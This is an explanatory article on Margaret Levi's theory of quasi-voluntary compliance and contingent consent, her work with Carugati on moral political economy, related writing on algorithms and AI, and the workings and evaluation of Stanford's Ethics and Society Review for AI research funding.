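# Margaret Levi on AI Governance, Research Ethics Review and Moral Political Economy

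## Who is Margaret Levi, and why does she think people comply with institutions?

Margaret Levi is an American political scientist who studies why people obey governments and other organizations, and when they refuse. She taught at the University of Washington from 1974 to 2014, then directed Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences until 2022. Her profile page, Stanford University's *Margaret Levi*, now lists her as emerita professor of political science, senior fellow at the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies, visiting professor at the London School of Economics, and co-director of the Ethics and Society Review, which requires Stanford researchers to address their projects' risks to society before they receive grant money. In 2019 she won the Johan Skytte Prize, the best-known award in her field, for "having laid the foundations of our understanding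 of why citizens accept state coercion," according to the Johan Skytte Prize's *Why die for the state?*. In 2023 she and ten co-authors published a paper on international institutions for advanced AI. She has written nearly all her work on AI with other people, but she developed the theory of compliance behind it in two books of her own, one about taxes and one about war, and extended it in a book about dockworkers with the political scientist John Ahlquist.

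### Taxes and quasi-voluntary compliance

*Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) is about why some rulers raised so much more revenue than others. University of California Press lists cases ranging from republican Rome through medieval France and England to the modern Australian income tax. Levi assumed that rulers take as much as they can, within the limits of their bargaining power and the costs of collection. She expected efficiency to explain most of the variation, but in her *Johan Skytte Prize Speech* (2019) she recalled finding that the political costs of bargaining with the people who pay and winning their acquiescence mattered far more. Philip the Fair of France, for instance, demanded money from his barons for a war, did not fight it, and kept the money. The next time he asked, he had to offer more and find a way to make his promises believable.

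Britain's first income tax, in 1799, required bargaining with a much wider public. Parliamentary leaders had to promise that taxpayers would get something back, that the money would reach the government and not the collectors' pockets, and that what people declared would stay private. Parliament even required a public burning of the tax records. (Officials kept secret copies in the basement of the tax authority, so at least some of the public's confidence was misplaced.)

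Levi concluded that the most successful revenue collection relied more on a sense of duty than on force, because no state can watch everyone. She calls the result quasi-voluntary compliance, meaning that people choose to obey a rule such as a tax, though the state can punish those who refuse. She argues that this requires people to be confident that the government is willing and able to deliver what it promised in return, that it collects the tax fairly by the standards of the day, and that it will find and punish free riders.

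In Levi's account, punishing free riders deters free riding and also reassures people who already think they ought to pay. They can trust that they will not be "suckers," handing over money when almost nobody else does.

An invented example shows how the two uses differ. Suppose a tax is 100, the chance of being caught evading it is 20%, and anyone caught must pay 300 in total, including back taxes. The expected cost of evading is 0.2 × 300 = 60, so someone who cares only about money evades and saves 40 on average. To deter that person, the government would have to catch more than one in three evaders or raise the total cost of being caught above 500.

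Suppose another person also feels a duty to pay, but only while the government seems trustworthy and other people seem to be paying. If we give the discomfort of shirking that duty a made-up value of 50, the total downside of evading is 60 + 50 = 110. That is more than the 100 she would lose by paying, so she pays. If she comes to believe that her neighbors are cheating, she no longer feels the duty, and the downside of evading falls back to 60. She then stops paying, even though the tax, the audits and the penalty haven't changed.

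The effect can spread. Imagine a town of 100 taxpayers in which 20 pay regardless and 80 pay only while they believe that at least 70 people do. If everyone expects compliance, all 100 pay. If a rumor goes round that half the town is cheating, the 80 stop paying, and soon more people are cheating than the rumor claimed. Raising the chance of being caught from 20% to 25% would raise the expected penalty only to 75, which is still too little to deter a purely selfish evader. But a few well-publicized prosecutions might bring the 80 back if they persuade people that cheating is rare.

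### Conscription and contingent consent

Taxes were a poor test of Levi's theory of compliance. Her evidence was mostly about what governments chose to do, and people have so many reasons to hide income that it is hard to tell whether someone pays out of duty or fear. So she turned to military service, where citizens act in the open. In *Consent, Dissent, and Patriotism* (1997) she studied who volunteers for war, who accepts the draft and who resists it, in Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and France over some 200 years. War is also the hardest case for any theory built on narrow self-interest because, as Levi observes, the benefits of a war could not outweigh, for the soldier, dying in it.

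Levi's answer is contingent consent, which means that people are willing to comply if the authority seems trustworthy and others are doing their share. The Cambridge University Press summary describes both conditions as fairness, by government and by fellow citizens, and limits the claim to most citizens of democracies, most of the time. The three conditions from the tax book fit within these two. Keeping promises and collecting taxes fairly make a government trustworthy, and catching free riders gives people reason to think that others are contributing.

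The clearest evidence comes from Canada. In both world wars, young men in Ontario volunteered in large numbers and the province later supported conscription, while in Quebec very few volunteered and many resisted the draft. English-speaking Canadians believed the federal government had broadly kept its side of the bargain. French speakers believed it had broken the terms of confederation, under which it had promised equal treatment and real bilingual schools in the English-speaking provinces and was supposed to consider conscription only if Canada itself was attacked.

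The comparison proves quite a lot, because the grievances were specific and Levi did not have to infer them from the refusal to fight. But the two groups differed in other ways. In *Trustworthy Government* (2022), Levi mentions that French speakers reasonably worried about receiving military orders in English, which not all of them understood. That is a good reason to stay home even under a government one trusts. Danger close to home matters too. According to the Johan Skytte Prize committee, the French state found it easier to persuade young men from regions bordering Germany to serve than those from some other regions.

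People can also refuse consent to one policy while still consenting to the rest. Many Americans protested against the Vietnam War even though they thought their government served them fairly well and they supported its other programs. Levi grants that some were protecting themselves, but others suffered greatly for their convictions.

Levi used game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, to keep such interpretations from becoming just-so stories. A model yields predictions on which rival explanations disagree, and the historian can then check them. She and four colleagues set out this method in *Analytic Narratives* (1998). In *The Power of Beliefs* (2022), an article in the *Annual Review of Political Science*, she describes her approach as a modified form of rational choice that leaves room for people's ethical and social concerns. She says she adopted it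 because she wanted to combine normative concerns with empirical work. This is hard to reconcile with the prize committee's earlier statement that how things should be "does not interest Levi."

### Trustworthiness rather than trust

Levi thinks trust is the wrong thing to aim at, so she avoids summarizing her theory as "people comply when they trust the government." In *A State of Trust* (1996), she treats trust as neither a virtue nor a vice. Trusting means taking a risk on someone who has an incentive to come through, and usually an institution has vetted that person or is ready to punish a betrayal. She measures trust by how little effort people put into checking up on the other party once they have decided to deal with them at all. By this measure, a rug seller who lets a stranger take a valuable carpet home before paying is trusting, regardless of how he would answer a survey.

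Distrust can therefore be the right response. Workers and managers have partly conflicting interests, and citizens have reason to be wary of state power. Distrust can even be productive when it drives people to build institutions that later make trusting easier. By 2022 Levi was saying more bluntly that trust as an attitude can get people conned, and that "we do not want to rely on trust when dealing with government." She would rather rely on arrangements that make officials act in the public's interest.

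Levi therefore focuses on trustworthiness, the qualities of an institution (competence, fairness, kept promises) that give people reason to trust it. She also criticizes surveys for asking about trust too generally. Someone who tells a pollster that they distrust "the government" may mean the current president or the office that issues driving licenses. General questions also hide differences between groups. Black Americans have little confidence in the police, for example, while other groups of Americans have a good deal. Graphs of declining American trust usually begin after the Second World War, and Levi suspects that if they began in the 1930s, the high trust of the 1950s might look like a brief exception.

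So Levi studies whether people comply, protest or refuse. But it is circular to infer distrust from a refusal to pay and then explain the refusal by the distrust. She concedes that noncompliance sometimes reflects only "venality, laziness, or ignorance," and she uses sermons, novels and proclamations to work out what an act meant to the people who did it. Her argument is strongest in cases like Quebec, where there is evidence of the broken promises apart from the behavior they are supposed to explain.

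Levi reports that during the COVID-19 pandemic, groups with more confidence in a government agency complied more with rules on distancing, masks and vaccination. But she also describes American vaccination as a case in which part of the population did not believe an "objectively trustworthy federal government", and she blames politicians who had deliberately cultivated distrust. Some people hesitated because they could not afford to lose a day's pay. If she is right, good performance does not secure compliance by itself, because people also have to perceive it, and others may be working to prevent that.

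Levi also separates trustworthiness from legitimacy, which she admits she neglected for a long time. A government is legitimate when it can appeal to widely accepted justifications for who holds power and what they do with it. An authoritarian state can be trustworthy in the narrow sense of keeping order, punishing free riders and running the trains on time. Levi therefore argues that trustworthiness is "at best" a necessary condition for people to regard a government as legitimate, not a sufficient one. For a democracy to be trustworthy, she also requires free and fair elections and decisions made through a reasonably representative process.

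### The union study and the community of fate

Taxpayers and soldiers belong to the country that benefits from their compliance. In *In the Interest of Others* (2013), Ahlquist and Levi studied a more puzzling case, in which members of an organization make sacrifices for people they will never meet. They compared four unions using eighty years of history. According to the University of Washington's *About the Book*, two of them, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU) on the American west coast and the Waterside Workers Federation in Australia, had long records of political activism. The other two, the Teamsters and the International Longshoremen's Association, were American transport unions that actively discouraged causes unrelated to their members' interests.

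The activist dockworkers helped people who could not repay them. In the 1930s they refused to load scrap iron for Japan to protest its occupation of Manchuria. In the late 1940s they refused to load arms onto Dutch ships bound for Indonesia, where the Dutch were fighting a rebellion, and later they refused cargo for apartheid South Africa.

Ahlquist and Levi's explanation begins with leaders who hold political commitments before they take office. OnLabor's *How Unions Can Expand Their Members' Community of Fate* sets out their argument that such a leader must win the wages and benefits people joined for before asking members to sacrifice. Success gives the leader leverage to ask for a "leadership rent," the extra that members will put up with to keep someone so effective. Leaders can take this rent in different forms. The book's chapter on the Teamsters and the Longshoremen's Association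 is titled "Pork, Perks, and Predation." The activist leaders instead asked members to support their causes, and members went along as long as the material benefits kept coming, which is the same contingent consent that Levi describes between citizens and the state.

The union's rules do much to stop such leaders from using the members for their own causes. They limit leaders' pay and let members remove them. *Union Democracy Reexamined* (Levi, Olson and colleagues, 2008) describes rank-and-file democracy in the ILWU: members vote directly on contracts and strikes, recalling an elected leader takes relatively little support, and local branches keep a good deal of autonomy. Members must also know enough to use these powers, and the hiring hall helped them learn. Before a coast-wide strike in 1934, dockworkers had to plead for jobs each day, and often to bribe whoever was hiring. The strike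 won the union control of hiring. The hall then shared out the work evenly and brought members together every day to wait for shifts and talk politics.

Levi and Ahlquist argue that some members came to see their own interests differently over time. They use the term "community of fate" for the people whose interests someone sees as bound up with their own and for whom they will make sacrifices. For most people this community is small, mainly family and friends. A retired Australian docker told them that he had never understood his union leader's communism. But when he learned at a union meeting what the Dutch ships were for, he thought it was not "fair dinkum," and he joined the boycott. He had new information from a source he trusted, and the union gave him a way to act on it.

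A rival explanation is that left-wing people joined left-wing unions. To test this, Ahlquist, Levi and Amanda Clayton surveyed ILWU members and compared them with similar people outside the union, and long-serving members with newer ones of the same age. They asked about trade, which dockworkers' wages depend on, and about voting, donations and protest. According to De Gruyter Brill's summary of the book, activist organizations "can profoundly transform" what members think they can achieve and what collective action they will contemplate. The comparison by length of service helps, but it can't fully rule out that members who disliked the politics left early. Four transport unions in two rather similar countries are also a narrow base. Levi is suitably modest about the study, which she calls "a proof of the possible" in *Expanding the Community of Fate by Expanding the Community of Care* (2025).

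A community of fate can be strong without being generous. In *Entwined Fates*, a conversation for the website Edge, Levi distinguishes inclusive, expanding communities from exclusive, narrowing ones, and gives the Munich beer hall as an example of the exclusive kind. She treats the inclusive kind as the keystone of a "moral political economy," her later project with Federica Carugati. Early in the pandemic, she wrote in *An Expanded Community Of Fate*, an essay for the magazine Noema, that the virus had already created such a community by making people aware of how much they depended on strangers. "I was wrong," Levi wrote in 2025. In the United States and elsewhere, she says, leaders stoked division and misinformation for their own advantage. Unlike the dockworkers, most people facing the virus did not have leaders who had earned a hearing, or a hall where they could argue with them.

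## What is a moral political economy, and what does it say about technology and democracy?

The dockworkers' unions were small, and their members already worked side by side. Levi next asked whether a whole economy could encourage people to act in the interest of strangers. She worked out her main answer with Federica Carugati, a political scientist who had written about the constitution of ancient Athens. Their short book *A Moral Political Economy* (2021) argues that economies embody moral and political choices, and that people can therefore remake them.

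### The case against homo economicus

Carugati and Levi use "political economic framework" to mean the rules for markets, firms and governments together with the values behind those rules. In this sense every framework is moral, including neoliberalism. They use that label, which they admit is contested, for the free-market, small-government outlook that has dominated since the 1980s. Neoliberalism prizes freedom from interference, especially government interference with business. They argue that its major achievement was to make its prescriptions look like descriptions of how people naturally behave, which they call a "parlor trick."

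Their evidence is historical. The Great Depression opened the way for the New Deal. Stagflation, the combination of high inflation and a stagnant economy, helped discredit the Keynesian policies that followed, which Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan then replaced. This history is good evidence that no framework is natural, but weaker evidence that people can choose the next one, because wars and depressions caused so much of the change.

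Carugati and Levi reply that a crisis only creates an opening, and that the ideas people have ready determine how they use it. Frances Perkins, Franklin Roosevelt's labor secretary, had designs for social insurance ready when the Depression made them politically possible. The economist Milton Friedman and his allies also prepared theories that politicians could turn into policy. Both attached their proposals to a moral story and found leaders who could tell it to the public.

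Each framework also assumes something about what motivates people. Neoliberalism assumes homo economicus, who weighs personal costs and benefits and little else. It therefore treats free riding as normal and economic failure as mostly the individual's own fault. It holds that firms should maximize profit, and that governments should protect property and supply the infrastructure that markets won't.

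Carugati and Levi accept that self-interest matters but think this account leaves out too much. They cite the psychologist Susan Fiske, who finds that people also want to belong, to share an understanding of the world and to trust others, and the economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis, whose "homo reciprocans" is inclined to return cooperation. Levi's Canadian research is a sharper test. In Mindscape's *Margaret Levi on Moral Political Economy*, a 2022 podcast interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, she pointed out that French-speaking Canadians were much less likely than English speakers to enlist in the Second World War, even though they were poorer and narrow self-interest should have drawn them to the army's paid jobs.

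An economist commenting under the interview replied that nobody in the profession thinks the rational choice model is always right, and that economists keep it as a benchmark because they have no equally workable alternative. That is a fair defense of the model as a research tool, but Carugati and Levi mainly object to institutions that treat it as the truth.

An invented example shows why the assumption matters for design. Suppose ten neighbors can each put $10 into a fund that triples the money and divides it equally. Each contribution returns only $3 to the person who makes it, so a selfish neighbor gives nothing. Yet if everyone gives, each gets back $30. A designer who expects selfishness must either make payment compulsory or abandon the fund. But if most neighbors would give as long as the others did, it may be enough to publish who has paid and agree on what happens to those who haven't.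 Carugati and Levi think cooperation lasts only where institutions support it, and they don't assume that people are reliably kind.

### Redesigning firms, work and government

The redesign is meant to achieve what the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson calls relational equality, in which people treat one another with respect and nobody dominates anyone else. People need enough resources to avoid depending on someone more powerful, though Carugati and Levi say this does not necessarily require wholesale redistribution. They also want governments to stop using economic growth as the goal and the measure of success.

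They endorse Anderson's case for laws that give workers power and dignity inside the corporation. They see unions as an important source of that power and blame the decline of manufacturing for weakening them. Levi told Mindscape that the 1930s law still governing American unions "barely works at all" after decades of minor adjustments.

For government, Carugati and Levi want more places where citizens can deliberate, and they cite philosophers who would limit the influence of money in politics. In the interview, Levi mentioned legislatures that fill their seats by lottery and local budgets that residents help decide, but said she was not advocating any of these experiments. She was more enthusiastic about a national convention in Australia. Rich Australians had been exploiting tax loopholes while workers had tax taken straight from their wages. Voters threw the government out, and the new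 prime minister, Bob Hawke, called the convention to rethink the system. Levi conceded that some of it was "smoke and mirrors," but she credited Hawke with rules that let people with opposing interests argue civilly and believe they had a chance of changing the result.

*Creating a New Moral Political Economy* (2023) made more specific proposals. Levi and the political scientist Henry Farrell edited it as an issue of *Dædalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. It has eleven lead essays, each with two responses, and grew out of a program at the Stanford center that Levi directed. According to CASBS's *Moral Political Economy*, the program's principal funders were the Hewlett Foundation and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman.

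Ahlquist, Levi's co-author on the union study, argues in the issue for "decent jobs," which give workers lasting influence over their terms and conditions. Rebecca Henderson wants firms to treat profit as a means to human flourishing. Richard Locke and colleagues compare companies that got through the pandemic by pushing costs onto workers with companies that invested in their workers. The philosopher Joshua Cohen doubts that the pandemic taught firms to be more generous, but he finds that treating workers better has operational benefits in electronics supply chains, because high turnover is expensive. The contributors broadly agree on a direction, but Levi did not sign their individual proposals.

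### The expanded community of fate

Levi and Carugati base their new economy on an "expanded" community of fate, which reaches beyond the groups people most naturally belong to and includes strangers who can never repay them. An obvious objection is that solidarity usually excludes somebody. The Nazis used the German word for a community of fate, *Schicksalsgemeinschaft*, to describe a racist nation. Carugati and Levi report that Barack Obama and his speechwriter cut the phrase from a speech when they learned this. This history is one reason Carugati and Levi insist that the community be "inclusive."

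In *Mobilizing in the Interest of Others*, the lead essay of the Dædalus issue, Levi and her colleague Zachary Ugolnik (2023) suggest ways to make a community inclusive. The world wars united people against a common enemy, and Levi and Ugolnik hope that climate disasters, pandemics and economic insecurity could unite people without making an enemy of another country. They also want shared places, such as libraries and parks, where different people meet. But they cite Heather McGhee's history of white local officials in the United States who filled public swimming pools with concrete rather than let Black and white residents mix. They conclude that leaders must also challenge the belief that one group's gain is another's loss.

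The dockworkers again provide the best evidence. Levi said on Mindscape that their first boycotts began when Chinese residents of cities such as San Francisco and Sydney came to them about the Japanese occupation of Manchuria. The residents said the victims were their brothers and sisters, and the dockworkers decided they were theirs too. So these outsiders had people nearby to speak for them, and the union had a way to respond. Levi was much less sure that this could work between the extremes of American politics. She said that some minorities "will hear no reason" and that everyone else has to contain the damage.

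The political scientist Prerna Singh warns in Dædalus that all communities have boundaries and treat some members as more typical than others. Levi's account offers practices that can counteract this danger but don't remove it, and people have to keep them up.

In 2025 Levi proposed care as a foundation, because nearly everyone gives or needs it at some point. An advantage is that it doesn't require an enemy. People would help strangers, believing that someone in the wider community would help them when they needed it. She acknowledges that people disagree intensely about who deserves care and who should pay.

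### Levi on platforms, algorithms and AI

Levi has written little about AI on her own. Carugati and Levi mention machine learning in one sentence of the opening chapter of *A Moral Political Economy* (2021), as a source of worries about fairness, human autonomy and the future of work. The book's bibliography includes research on biased algorithms and on auditing AI systems. Levi also took part in Stanford HAI's *AI and Democracy* (2021), a panel on a book about digital technology in general. Most of what she has said about technology concerns platforms and online tools.

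Levi's most direct criticism of a technology company is *Mark Zuckerberg Runs a Nation-state, and He's the King* (Farrell, Levi and O'Reilly, 2018). They responded to Zuckerberg's remark that Facebook was in many ways "more like a government than a traditional company" by arguing that research on political economy shows how hard it is to check a king. According to H2O's *Internet & Society*, an online casebook for a 2019 course, they suggested that powerful platform managers should "tie their own hands" for the public's sake. Like Philip the Fair, these managers have the problem of making their promises believable.

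In a 2020 Noema essay that she wrote alone, Levi praised Wikipedia for inventing ways to correct its mistakes and described projects that use blockchains (shared digital ledgers) to decentralize government. She found such experiments exciting but "not enough," because they treat governance as an engineering problem. An expanded community of fate also requires people to change their beliefs about how the world works and who is winning and losing, and to adopt norms of fairness as their own.

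In 2022 Carroll suggested to Levi that the information ecosystem might make it impossible for people to recognize any common threat, and she agreed that he should take the possibility seriously. She added that the printing press, newspapers and radio had also given different publics different facts, though digital media are faster and more intense. She found it newly revealing how firmly people hold false beliefs when they meet contrary information. A year later Levi and Ugolnik wrote that redesigning social media for democratic engagement would become a prerequisite for an expanded community of fate.

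By 2025 Levi was more tentative, writing that digital tools often contribute to alienation and polarization but can widen a community of fate under the right conditions, which researchers are "just beginning to learn." She also remarked in passing that carers "can be human or technological." In the same essay she argued that people must be able to believe that their paid caregivers are competent and have their interests at heart, and that governments should provide safeguards because nobody can count on personal attachment. She did not apply this standard to machines, though doing so would require considerable proof from the companies that make them.

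### Farrell's work on algorithms

Levi's co-editor Farrell has developed a fuller theory with the sociologist Marion Fourcade in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (2023). The paper starts from the political scientist James Scott's account of "high modernism," in which states sorted people into simple categories so that they could govern them. Officials imposed surnames to collect taxes, for example, and redesigned the streets of Paris to make control easier. Farrell and Fourcade call the use of machine learning to do similar work "high-tech modernism." Levi commented on a draft, but the argument is theirs.

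"The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism," by Henry Farrell and Marion Fourcade, describes algorithms as part bureaucracy, because they assign people to categories, and part market, because they keep adjusting who gets what as people respond. But people often don't know which category they are in, and the category may not be one they would recognize, which makes it hard to object.

Their main example is credit. American lenders once refused loans to whole neighborhoods, mostly poor and Black, in a practice known as redlining. Anyone could see the discrimination on a map. After the law forbade this, lenders increasingly turned to individual risk scores. Some newer systems even use the average battery level of an applicant's phone. Racial disparities can persist, but a rejected applicant sees only a personal score and has no obvious group to organize with. Farrell and Fourcade conclude that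 such classifications have "made it harder for people to identify their common fate."

If they are right, this is a serious problem for Levi, because the dockworkers she writes about could see one another and knew who their employer was. The essay gives a plausible mechanism and good illustrations but doesn't measure how much organizing has declined as a result. William Janeway, an economist who responded in Dædalus, points to a growing political reaction in competition policy and the labor market, so people have evidently found something to organize around.

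Farrell has since applied related ideas to large language models. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), he and the statistician Cosma Shalizi argue that these models are best understood alongside markets and bureaucracies, as ways of reorganizing relationships among people. A model connects its users to the people who wrote its training text. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a complaint to a landlord seems to be dealing only with a machine, but is drawing on the work of many writers.

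Farrell and Shalizi also dismiss much talk of artificial general intelligence as 1990s science fiction, and they call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. That view is harder to defend now that companies run models as agents on long tasks, and when they describe models as loosely approximating human reasoning, they understate what current systems can do. But their point about hidden relationships among people does not depend on how well the models reason.

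### Disagreement, power and prices

People disagree about whose morality an economy should embody. Carugati and Levi answer that a liberal economy should tolerate many ideas of the good life and secure the conditions under which people can argue about them as equals. This is a better answer than saying that neoliberalism is moral too, which doesn't tell anyone which morality to prefer. "Egalitarian Pluralism," a response in Dædalus, applies their answer to care, proposing generous redistribution and recognition of many different care arrangements. This reduces the disagreement but doesn't end it, because someone who thinks that employers should have wide authority, or that religious duties come before equal standing, will not regard relational equality as neutral.

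Powerful firms can also block the redesign. The historian Margaret O'Mara explains in the same issue why technology companies are unlikely to reform themselves. They pay staff partly in shares, which discourages employee activism, and special classes of stock keep founders in control. She thinks regulation may work better. But the political scientist Chloe Thurston uses American housing to show that harmful markets create groups that defend them against reform.

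Of the three objections, this one has the weakest answer. Carugati and Levi reply that economic elites have made concessions before, when pressure from elections and mass movements convinced them that their own security depended on other people's welfare. The dockworkers could stop a ship from sailing, but Levi admits that most people "can't find that point of leverage." Ahlquist expects changes in technology and firm structure to make workplace organizing even harder. Levi and Ugolnik note that the Biden administration hired several people from their program and tried some of their proposals, but they say the social movement they need has not fully formed.

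Market liberals argue instead that prices coordinate strangers better than solidarity does. The introduction to *A Political Economy of Justice* traces the idea to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that markets have better information about people's needs and abilities than any state administration could. In Hayek's own example, if a source of tin dries up, the price rises, and users all over the world economize without knowing why or caring about one another.

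Levi and Ugolnik largely concede the point, writing that beliefs and empathy "cannot buy bread." They want markets to distribute goods without exploitation. The philosopher Debra Satz adds in *Dædalus* that markets let people cooperate while disagreeing about how to live, though she wants democracies to limit the scope of markets. In *Foundations of an Expanded Community of Fate*, the economists Samuel Bowles and Wendy Carlin treat markets, states and civil society as parts of one design. Solidarity therefore has a smaller role than Levi's language sometimes suggests, which is to win support for fair rules and for things like care that markets provide badly.

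Hayek's defense also doesn't automatically extend to platforms. A feed may respond to millions of users, as a price does, but as Farrell and Fourcade point out, the company that runs it chooses what its algorithm maximizes, such as the time people spend scrolling.

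## How does Stanford's Ethics and Society Review work, and does it change AI research?

Since 2020, researchers who want money from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) have had to complete the Ethics and Society Review (ESR), in which they explain how their project might harm society and what they will do about it. Imposing this condition takes only a willing funder, not the mass movement that Carugati and Levi's new economy needs. Levi is one of the ESR's four faculty founders. The founders wrote the ESR's main evaluation with two colleagues, so it is hard to isolate her own contribution.

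### What IRBs leave out

American universities already had institutional review boards (IRBs), which review risks to people who take part in research. They apply principles from the Belmont Report of 1979, a response to abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment. Under the Common Rule, the federal regulation that governs them, IRBs should not weigh "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research."

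Much AI research never reaches an IRB. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) explains that boards such as Stanford's do not count the study of an algorithm as research on human subjects. Even when a study has participants, researchers may not consider risks beyond the laboratory. David Magnus, a medical ethicist and ESR founder, recalls a team that considered every risk to the people testing its wearable robots but overlooked the privacy problems that could arise once people wore them in daily life.

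Other remedies reach too few people or come too late, because checklists attract researchers who already care and conferences that require ethics statements see the work when it is finished. Funders often ask about a project's impact, but *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that they mostly ask about benefits, which gives applicants little reason to mention harms. In one case where applicants had to discuss risks, most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and none discussed future effects on society.

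The ESR grew out of a rejected grant application by the philosopher Debra Satz and the computer scientist Michael Bernstein. In an email about the rejection, Satz remarked that IRBs dealt with risks to human subjects rather than risks to human society. Bernstein recalls in *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, from the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences, that the remark "rattled around in my brain" until he turned it into the idea of an ethics review tied to funding. He took the idea to Levi, who had been pursuing similar goals in the social sciences. They pitched it to HAI, whose leaders introduced them to Magnus.

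Bernstein says the central idea was his. Levi directed the Stanford center that coordinated and evaluated the review, and she calls two colleagues there, Betsy Rajala and Quinn Waeiss, "the key players."

### How a project gets its money

Applicants submit a statement of about one page with their grant proposal. The instructions, in Stanford Ethics and Society Review's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, are to describe each risk, state a principle that researchers in their field should follow, and show how their design applies it. A team whose sensor could help employers spy on workers might adopt the principle that people should control data about themselves, and commit to keeping the data on the user's device. The founders began requiring such commitments after early applicants named risks but argued that these were unlikely.

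HAI first judges the proposals on academic merit and forwards the ones it would like to fund. The ESR assigns each to at least two faculty panelists, one from the project's broad field and one with a different perspective. The panelists score their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments, but the researchers see only the comments. The panel then meets to discuss the hardest cases. It clears some projects and asks other teams to respond or revise. A faculty chair handles these exchanges, partly so that panelists can criticize their colleagues anonymously.

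Once the panel is satisfied, the ESR recommends the project and HAI releases the money. According to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, the panel's exchange with the researchers takes one to two weeks.

The ESR works through funding because the university has few other ways to influence researchers. Most AI researchers at Stanford can work without an IRB's permission, but they often need funding. Making ethics review a condition of grants also reaches people who wouldn't volunteer for it, while they can still change their data, methods or collaborators. The European Union had already linked ethics review to funding. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes an ethics review of every proposal that the EU's research program was considering for funding. Unlike an ordinary ethics review, the ESR leaves the protection of research participants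 to the IRB and concentrates on the effects of research after it leaves the lab.

HAI insisted on keeping the final decision on grants. The ESR can recommend against one, and if the panel and the researchers can't agree, HAI's leaders decide. Levi put this more gently in Stanford HAI's *A New Approach To Mitigating AI’s Negative Impact* (2021), saying that the ESR raises questions but "the decisions are ultimately up to the individual researcher." Researchers do decide how to do the research, but HAI decides whether to fund it.

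### The tutoring project and other cases

One of the large grants was for new AI tutors. Six faculty members from computer science, education and psychology planned to test them online and in schools. The panel asked whether schools might use the tutors to justify replacing teachers. The researchers had written that their tools would "force-multiply teachers," and the panel asked what in the design would make that happen. It also asked whether the data would include students from different backgrounds and how the team would recruit them.

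The panel's most technical question was what the system would optimize. A tutor that learns to maximize long-term engagement may favor the students who are easiest to keep, even if nobody intended this. Suppose an hour of extra help raises one student's chance of finishing a course from 70% to 90%, and a struggling student's from 20% to 30%. Helping the first student improves the result twice as much, so the system learns to neglect the one more likely to drop out.

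The researchers promised to design the tutor for use with a teacher in the room. A team member who specialized in inclusive education would lead the work on representation, and the team would test whether the system worked for diverse groups. They answered the concern about optimization by saying that solving this problem was one of the aims of the research, and they promised to consult experts in educational equity throughout. The panel was satisfied and approved the proposal.

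Some of these promises are stronger than others. Tests with diverse groups could reveal that the tutor fails some students. But the assumption about teachers binds the researchers, not a school district that later uses their work. On optimization, the researchers promised little more than to work on the problem, though that may be all anyone could honestly offer before the research began.

The ESR approved a project on sensing stress at work with a weaker commitment. The applicants recognized that oppressive employers might use the technology, but at first they said only that they would take privacy seriously. After meeting with an ESR chair, they promised to explain in every paper why their privacy protections were important. This might influence other engineers, but it wouldn't stop an employer who didn't care about privacy.

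The civil engineer Sarah Billington made more substantial changes. Her team was designing buildings that sense and respond to their occupants' well-being, and the panel worried that employers could use the sensors to monitor staff. Stanford HAI reported that the team was considering new ways to aggregate and anonymize the data and had expanded its research into what people want done with information about them.

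### The first-year evaluation

In its first year, the ESR reviewed 41 proposals. It required at least one round of revision for all 6 large grants and 10 of the 35 seed grants (smaller awards for early work). It eventually supported all 41.

The best evidence that the panel added something is that panelists raised new risks on 26 of the 35 seed-grant projects, which Bernstein and colleagues found by comparing researchers' statements with the panelists' comments. Researchers wrote most often about unrepresentative data, while panelists most often added harms to particular groups. But many applicants hadn't understood what the ESR was for, since 14 of the 35 statements discussed risks that belonged with the IRB. Panelists were also better at finding problems than solving them, and suggested specific precautions on only six projects. Some researchers complained that they couldn't tell which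 of the panel's concerns were serious.

The founders also surveyed the leaders of the seed projects, and researchers from 23 projects replied. Of the respondents, 58% said the ESR had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021), the version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), reports the same results with 95% confidence intervals of 37% to 77% for influence on design and 87% to 100% for willingness to return. These ranges reflect the uncertainty of a small sample.

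Those percentages represent very few people. The intervals and the charts in the earlier version both imply about 26 responses, so 58% is 15 people, five of whom only "somewhat" agreed. Among researchers who had to revise, the 67% who reported an influence were four people out of six. About eight of the 26 would return only if the review were compulsory. The survey also left out the large-grant teams, all of which had to revise.

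Interviews with 16 researchers clarified what "influence" meant. Four could name concrete changes, and one of these had changed the project's guiding question. Six were too early in their projects to name any but expected the ESR to affect their work. Five reported no change. The remaining researcher had already collected the data that worried the panel, so even a review at the grant stage can come too late.

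All of this relies on researchers' own reports. The founders did not measure attitudes beforehand and had no comparison group. Some applicants had chosen the grant program because of the ESR, and they were probably already more interested in ethics than their colleagues. The people who designed the review also evaluated it, though researchers from outside the ESR and HAI faculty conducted the interviews. The ESR plausibly changed a few research plans, since people could say what they had changed. The evaluation can't establish how many of those plans would have changed anyway, or whether the finished research did less harm.

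### Coaching or gatekeeping

Levi calls the ESR "more of a collaborative than a compliance model," and its instructions describe the panel as a coach. The founders argue that nobody can remove every risk from research, so it is useful to help researchers foresee and reduce harms. Levi hopes that thinking about social consequences will become "second nature." If it does, projects that no panel reviews could benefit too.

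One earth scientist's experience supports this approach. The panel asked how a project on sea levels would share its findings with nearby Indigenous communities. The researcher replied that sea levels don't rise more for communities because they live near an ice sheet, and the panelists accepted the correction. The researcher said that with a bureaucratic form, the team would have had to come up with some sort of answer anyway.

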